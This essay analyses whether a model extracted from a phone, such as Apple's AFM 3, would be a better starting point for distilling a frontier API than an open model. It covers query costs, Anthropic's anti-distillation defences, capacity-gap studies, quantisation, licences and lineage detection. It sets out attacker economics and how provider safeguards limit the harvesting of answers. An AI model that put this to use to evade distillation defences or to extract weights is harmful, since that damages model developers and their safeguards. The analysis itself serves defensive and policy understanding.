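| Queries | Short answers from Opus 5 | Saving of 25% | Long answers from Fable 5 | Saving of 25% |
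|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $39 | $10 | $502 | $126 |
| 52,000 | $2,002 | $501 | $26,104 | $6,526 |
| 800,000 | $30,800 | $7,700 | $401,600 | $100,400 |

The earlier examples' price of one cent per query was therefore too low for a frontier model, and the savings are correspondingly larger. They are still trivial for 1,000 queries. For 52,000 queries, a saving of $500 would barely pay for a day of an engineer's time, though $6,500 might cover a simple extraction. Repeating s1 from scratch takes 59,000 queries, so it belongs in the same row. Only an attacker who makes hundreds of thousands of queries and needs long answers would save enough to pay for serious work on the device.

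At these prices, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would cost between $0.6 million and $8 million. A phone-sized model is of little use to attackers who spend this much, because those companies train far larger models.

Hidden reasoning raises the attacker's price per usable token. If 9,000 of the 10,000 output tokens are reasoning that Anthropic withholds, the attacker pays 50 cents for 1,000 tokens of training text. This makes each saved query worth more, but it also makes an open teacher, which shows all its reasoning, more attractive.

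A 25% saving is also equivalent to a quality difference of only about 1.8 points at the rate of improvement in the Thinking Machines run ($10 \times \log_5(1/0.75)$). An attacker who found an open model with the same learning curve that scored two points higher than the extracted student would save at least as much, without having to extract a model from a phone.

### If queries become scarce

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can buy as many answers as the budget allows, which providers are trying to prevent. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which quotes Anthropic as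 saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

Anthropic limits access to Claude's reasoning, runs classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract it, and tightens usage limits for accounts that keep trying. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand, and that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. *Preserved thinking* describes tighter rules on how customers can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning in later requests. The rules applied first to new accounts and cover every account on Anthropic's newest models.

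These measures forced some developers to change their software, and according to 许, Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. Refusing that traffic makes the defences more credible, since a company has little reason to turn away paying customers for show. However, the size of the reduction is Anthropic's own early estimate, and it covers only reasoning. An attacker who wants ordinary answers, such as summaries or translations, may find them much less scarce.

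If an attacker can get only a fixed number of answers, the price per query stops mattering. The better starting model is the one that scores higher after that many answers, because the attacker can't buy more to make up the difference. A student that needs fewer queries therefore becomes more valuable as defences improve, which is the best reply to the argument that the savings are too small to matter.

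How much more valuable the extracted student becomes when answers are scarce depends on the shape of the learning curves. If both starting models follow parallel lines with the slope from the Thinking Machines run, a tenfold cut in answers would lower each model's score by about 14 points. The extracted student's lead would stay at 1.8 points, which offsets only about an eighth of that loss. To offset all of it, the student would have to need only a tenth as many queries as the other starting model (a query ratio of 0.1), and no experiment suggests that closeness to a teacher saves that many.

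An extracted student's lead over an open model could also be larger when the attacker has only a few thousand answers. In Liu, Ma and colleagues' experiments, an already fine-tuned student outperformed a raw one mainly when data was scarce. But s1's open starting model improved a lot with only 1,000 examples, so scarcity could equally favour whichever model learned most in pretraining.

Anthropic's defences don't yet make any known extracted model more useful, because no shipped model is known to be a student of Claude. AFM 3 would become more useful only if Google made Gemini's answers similarly hard to collect. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that attackers will otherwise move to less protected models. An attacker who can switch teachers easily has less reason to value a student close to any one of them.

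## How size, compression and legal risk limit the extracted model

An extracted student could be close to its teacher and still be a poor model to train. Its small size limits it just as it would limit an open model of the same size. It also has limits that an open model doesn't, which come from how its developer prepared it for a device and how the attacker obtained it.

### The capacity gap

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past a certain point, a small student can get worse as its teacher improves, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it at Apple by training students from scratch on teachers' probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that a student's loss on ordinary text follows this relation:

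$$L_S = L_T + \underbrace{\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}}_{\text{teacher factor}}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and the teacher, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it is distilled on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached if trained on $D_S$ tokens without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the results.

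The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The shortfall shrinks with a larger student or more data, but it grows with a better teacher because the teacher factor increases as $L_T$ falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's loss improves from 2.2 to 2.0 while the shortfall grows from 0.3 to 0.6. The student's loss then rises from 2.5 to 2.6.

The shift between the two regimes depends on the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$, so Busbridge and colleagues describe the gap as one in learning capacity, which depends only partly on size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gave an earlier rule of thumb based on size alone, in which the best teacher is about two and a half times the size of the student. For a 3-billion-parameter phone model, that would be a teacher with 7.5 billion parameters. Frontier models are almost certainly far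 larger. An attacker can't shrink them, but could query one of the provider's smaller models instead.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary pretraining always caught up with distillation, given enough text. A thoroughly pretrained open model may therefore match a distilled phone model of the same size before the attacker buys any answers from the API. But their law describes training from scratch, so it can't be used to predict how much a finished model would gain from fine-tuning.

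### Small students and long reasoning

Fine-tuning experiments show a similar limit. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long reasoning, which included second thoughts and checks, with training on short reasoning. They also compared solutions from a Qwen2.5 teacher with 72 billion parameters with solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for six of the students.

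| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

At 3 billion parameters, the size of AFM 3 Core, short reasoning worked slightly better than long, and the 72B teacher was barely better than the 3B one. At 32 billion, long reasoning added almost 14 points. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) still described this pattern, summarising earlier work as showing that small students learn better from short solutions and don't always gain from the strongest teacher.

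The limit depends partly on the training data and the choice of student. The 3B Qwen model reached 45.9 when Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long reasoning with four parts short. They also found that a small model specialised in mathematics handled long reasoning better than a general one, and suspect that small students struggle partly because they lack knowledge of the subject. That is a bad sign for Core Advanced, which is weak at mathematics. An attacker could instead choose a small open model that is already good at the subject.

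Given these results, hidden reasoning is less of a loss for a small student. Claude and Gemini customers mostly get short finished answers, which seem to suit a 3B model quite well. The 32B model would lose more, but with short reasoning it still scored 16 points higher than the 3B model.

On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher is only slightly larger than the student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest of the four teachers, a Qwen3-4B model with further reinforcement learning, was the least effective, and the student trained with it stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7B teacher that also had further reinforcement learning produced the best student.

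*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* explains the failure with a measure of whether the teacher's scores favour correct answers. For each answer the student writes, take the average over its tokens of $\Delta\ell = \log p - \log q_\theta$, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The measure is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Delta\ell} \mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\overline{\Delta\ell} \mid \text{wrong}\right]$$

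For the strongest teacher it was negative throughout, so the training signal favoured the student's wrong answers over its right ones.

The gap in ability can't be the whole explanation. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, a similar 4B teacher raised the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B's score by more than 13 points. The student in the failed run had only been pretrained, so post-training may matter as much as size. An extracted student has already been post-trained, but so have most open models an attacker would consider.

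### Choosing a larger start

The most systematic study of size is *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026). They paired five sizes of Qwen2.5 teacher with five sizes of student, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in 25 training runs on mathematics. Early in each run, the student's score rose in proportion to how far the student had moved from its initial behaviour, measured by the square root of the KL divergence. Teachers closer to the student's size tended to raise the score more for the same amount of movement.

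The smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3B teacher and dropped to 37.7% with a 14B one. The 14B student kept improving with larger teachers, from 77.7% with the 0.5B teacher to 87.3% with the 14B one. Larger students also did better with the same weak teacher. With the 0.5B teacher, which itself scored 39.8%, a 3B student reached 61.4% and a 14B student reached 77.7%. The law that Bao and colleagues fitted implies that doubling the student's size removes about 19% of its remaining errors if the teacher stays the same and is no larger than the student ($2^{-0.30} \approx 0.81$).

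An attacker who starts from open models can respond to the capacity gap by downloading a larger one, as the s1 team did with a 32B model. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and an attacker with a copy of it has no practical way to add more. Apple expanded its 2025 phone model into a larger one, but that took another trillion tokens of training.

Core Advanced is a partial exception, since its 20 billion parameters may let it store more facts than a 4B model, though it does no more computation per token. Open models mostly lose their size advantage if the attacker needs a model that runs on a phone, because the final model must be small either way. An attacker could still train a large open model first and then distil it into a small one.

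### What compression removes

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. For its 2025 phone model, Apple used 2 bits per weight, which allows four values: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale. If the scale is 0.2, the permitted weights are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and four invented weights change as follows:

| Original weight | Stored weight |
|---|---|
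| 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 |
| −0.22 | −0.3 |

The two middle weights are now identical, and the file contains no record that they ever differed. Storing the copied weights with more bits would leave room for new changes but would not restore the lost detail. Training within the four permitted values is also difficult, because one training step might move a weight by 0.001, but a weight stored as 0.1 has to move by 0.1 before it rounds to 0.3.

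Developers reduce the damage with quantisation-aware training. The training software keeps a precise copy of every weight, runs the model with rounded versions, and applies each correction to the precise copy. Small corrections then add up until a weight rounds to a different value. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would normally block the corrections, so the software treats the slope as one. The customer's device receives only the rounded weights.

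Compressed to 2 bits, Apple's model still works well enough for a phone. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that compression lowered the 2025 model's score from 67.8 to 64.4 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, even with the adapters Apple added to recover quality. Apple also found training at 2 bits unusually sensitive to its settings and had to lower the learning rate to keep it stable. An attacker training the extracted model would face the same difficulty and would not have Apple's full-precision weights or original training data.

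The three-point loss from compression is small, but it alone could plausibly cancel the benefit of starting close to a teacher, which is likely to be small too. In the Thinking Machines run, a 25% saving in queries corresponded to a lead of only about 1.8 points. The two figures come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable.

### Fine-tuning from compressed weights

Fine-tuning can recover much of what a model loses when compressed to 4 bits. In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) fine-tuned 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training only a 16-bit adapter in each case. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the 4-bit version scored 49.1% before training, against 56.9% for the 16-bit version. Training narrowed the gap from almost eight points to two, with scores of 65.1% and 67.1%. On AlpacaEval, a test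 of general instruction following, the trained 4-bit version finished ten points behind, with a win rate of 68.3% against 78.6%.

The amount of data may also matter. Wu and colleagues also developed a way to train a model while keeping its main weights at 4 bits throughout. With 7,000 examples, a 1B Llama model trained this way scored up to 41.6% on GSM8K, compared with 38.9% for one trained from 16-bit weights. With 167,000 examples, the model trained from 16-bit weights scored higher, at 55.9% compared with 54.5%. Wu and colleagues think coarse weights may help prevent overfitting when data is scarce. An attacker who buys hundreds of thousands of answers would probably be better off starting from 16-bit weights, though the difference was small.

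Results at 2 bits are much worse. In *LoTA-QAF*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-3.1-8B to three levels of precision and then trained a 16-bit adapter for each task. Before compression, the model scored 68.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Precision | MMLU before fine-tuning | GSM8K after fine-tuning | Database queries after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 66.9% | 70.2% | 76.7% |
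| 3 bits | 38.6% | 65.7% | 75.8% |
| 2 bits | 26.5% | 34.1% | 72.5% |

The 2-bit model could still learn to write database queries, which follow a narrow format, but it lost about half its score on word problems that need several correct steps in a row. In *Balancing Fidelity and Plasticity* (2025), 2-bit versions of the same model made with another method did worse, scoring zero on GSM8K even after fine-tuning on 52,000 examples.

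A copy of a phone model should do better than these 2-bit versions. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of a finished model, which almost destroyed its performance, while Apple trained its 2025 model to work with rounded weights and lost only three points on MMLU. App developers have also trained adapters for new tasks on Apple's model. No experiment appears to have compared large-scale fine-tuning of such a model with fine-tuning of its 16-bit original, so how much performance is lost by starting from the compressed copy is unknown. Where the original is an open model, as Gemma 4 is for Nano 4, the attacker can avoid the problem by downloading the original.

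### A model built for one device

An unusual file format can make a model harder to fine-tune, even when the developer wants people to use it. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format, with published designs and working software, but LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that there was little community support for training in that format. Most fine-tuning examples converted the weights to 16 bits first. NVIDIA recommended the same because training directly at 4 bits had not yet proved stable.

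Core Advanced comes with neither. In Simon's measurements, it ran on Apple's Neural Engine, a processor for running models, and chose a new set of experts about every 32 tokens. Many open models with experts choose new ones for every token, and standard training software is built for that. An attacker would have to reproduce Apple's selection method closely enough to train through it, and mistakes could be hard to distinguish from poor learning by the model. AFM 3 Core is an ordinary dense model, so it should be easier to work with.

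This work adds to the fixed cost $E$ that savings on queries must cover, and it could easily cost more than the $500 to $6,500 that an attacker with 52,000 queries might save at a query ratio of 0.75. An open model usually works with common training software from the day it is released.

### Cheap to train because it is small

A small extracted model needs much less hardware to train than a large open one. Updating every weight takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction of the correction), and 12 for a higher-precision copy of the weight and two running averages used in training. Processing the training text takes additional memory.

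| Starting model | Parameters | Memory to train every weight | Memory for 4-bit weights under an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 48 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Open model of the same size | 3 billion | 48 GB | 1.5 GB |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 320 GB | 10 GB |
| Large open model | 32 billion | 512 GB | 16 GB |

One processor with 80 GB of memory could hold the 3B model during training, while the 32B model would need at least seven such processors. The first two rows are identical, so this saving comes entirely from size, and an attacker could get it from an open 3B model too. Most of the saving disappears with Core Advanced, because training the whole model requires keeping all 20 billion parameters in memory, even though few are active at once.

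The last column shows why a large open model may still be affordable to train. An attacker can freeze its weights at 4 bits and train only an adapter, which needs little memory. Processor time is also a minor obstacle for small datasets. Training s1's 32B model took about 7 processor-hours, or $21 at an assumed $3 per hour, so using a model a tenth of that size would save less than $20.

### Licences and the law

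Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use but requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep the notices and mark changed files. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the same licence, but Qwen2.5-3B, for example, has a research licence that rules out commercial use. According to Simon, Apple's licence forbids decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering its software.

Distilling a frontier API carries legal risk whichever student model the attacker starts from. AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and OpenAI regarded DeepSeek's alleged distillation as a breach of its terms. An attacker who starts from Gemma or Qwen faces only that risk, while one who starts from AFM 3 also risks a claim from Apple over the extracted weights.

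How strong Apple's claim would be depends on the area of law:

- **Contract.** Breach of the licence is the most straightforward claim, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who received the weights from a third party may never have accepted Apple's terms.
- **Copyright.** American copyright protects works with a human author, and an automated process sets a model's weights. Developers can argue that their choices of data and design shaped the result. No court appears to have settled the question.
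- **Trade secrets.** The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is harder to show for a file on millions of devices, though encryption would help. American federal law doesn't count reverse engineering in itself as an improper way to learn a secret. A licence that forbids it makes the position less certain.
- **Circumvention.** American law also forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Whether that covers an encrypted model depends partly on whether copyright protects the weights or other material behind the same lock.

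How the law treats copying a model may differ between countries. Copying is risky even where the law is unclear, because a company can sue on several grounds at once and a small developer may be unable to afford the defence.

### Tracing a model back to its source

A developer has to discover the copying before it can sue. Comparing weights is the strongest way to detect it if investigators can get both files. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy stays far closer to the original than a separately trained model would be. A copy that began at 2 bits might also keep many weights clustered around the original four values.

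If investigators can access the suspect model only through an API, they have to compare its outputs with the original model's. Liu, Zhao and colleagues include one such lineage test, DuFFin, in their benchmark of extraction attacks. DuFFin gives the same diagnostic prompts to suspect models and unrelated control models, then measures how well agreement with the original separates the two groups.

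Such a test would be harder to interpret for a student model distilled from Gemini. A Gemma model trained on Gemini's answers may agree with AFM 3 simply because both learned from Gemini. A reliable test would need such Gemma models as controls, and no published test appears to have tried to tell the two starting points apart.

False alarms also matter when few models are copies. Suppose a test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If 10 of 1,000 small models descend from AFM 3, the test will flag 9 of them, along with about 50 that don't. A flag from an output test with those error rates could justify examining a model's weights more closely, but not an accusation of copying.

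### Who would care about the risk

The legal risk matters most to people who have to show their model to others. A company that sells a product, seeks investment or wants to be acquired may have to explain where its weights came from. A university group needs to describe its starting model to publish. Anyone who releases the finished weights lets Apple compare them directly with its own. For all of them, a clean licence is probably worth more than a 25% saving on queries.

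Someone who uses the model privately, or who works where Apple would struggle to enforce its rights, has less to fear.
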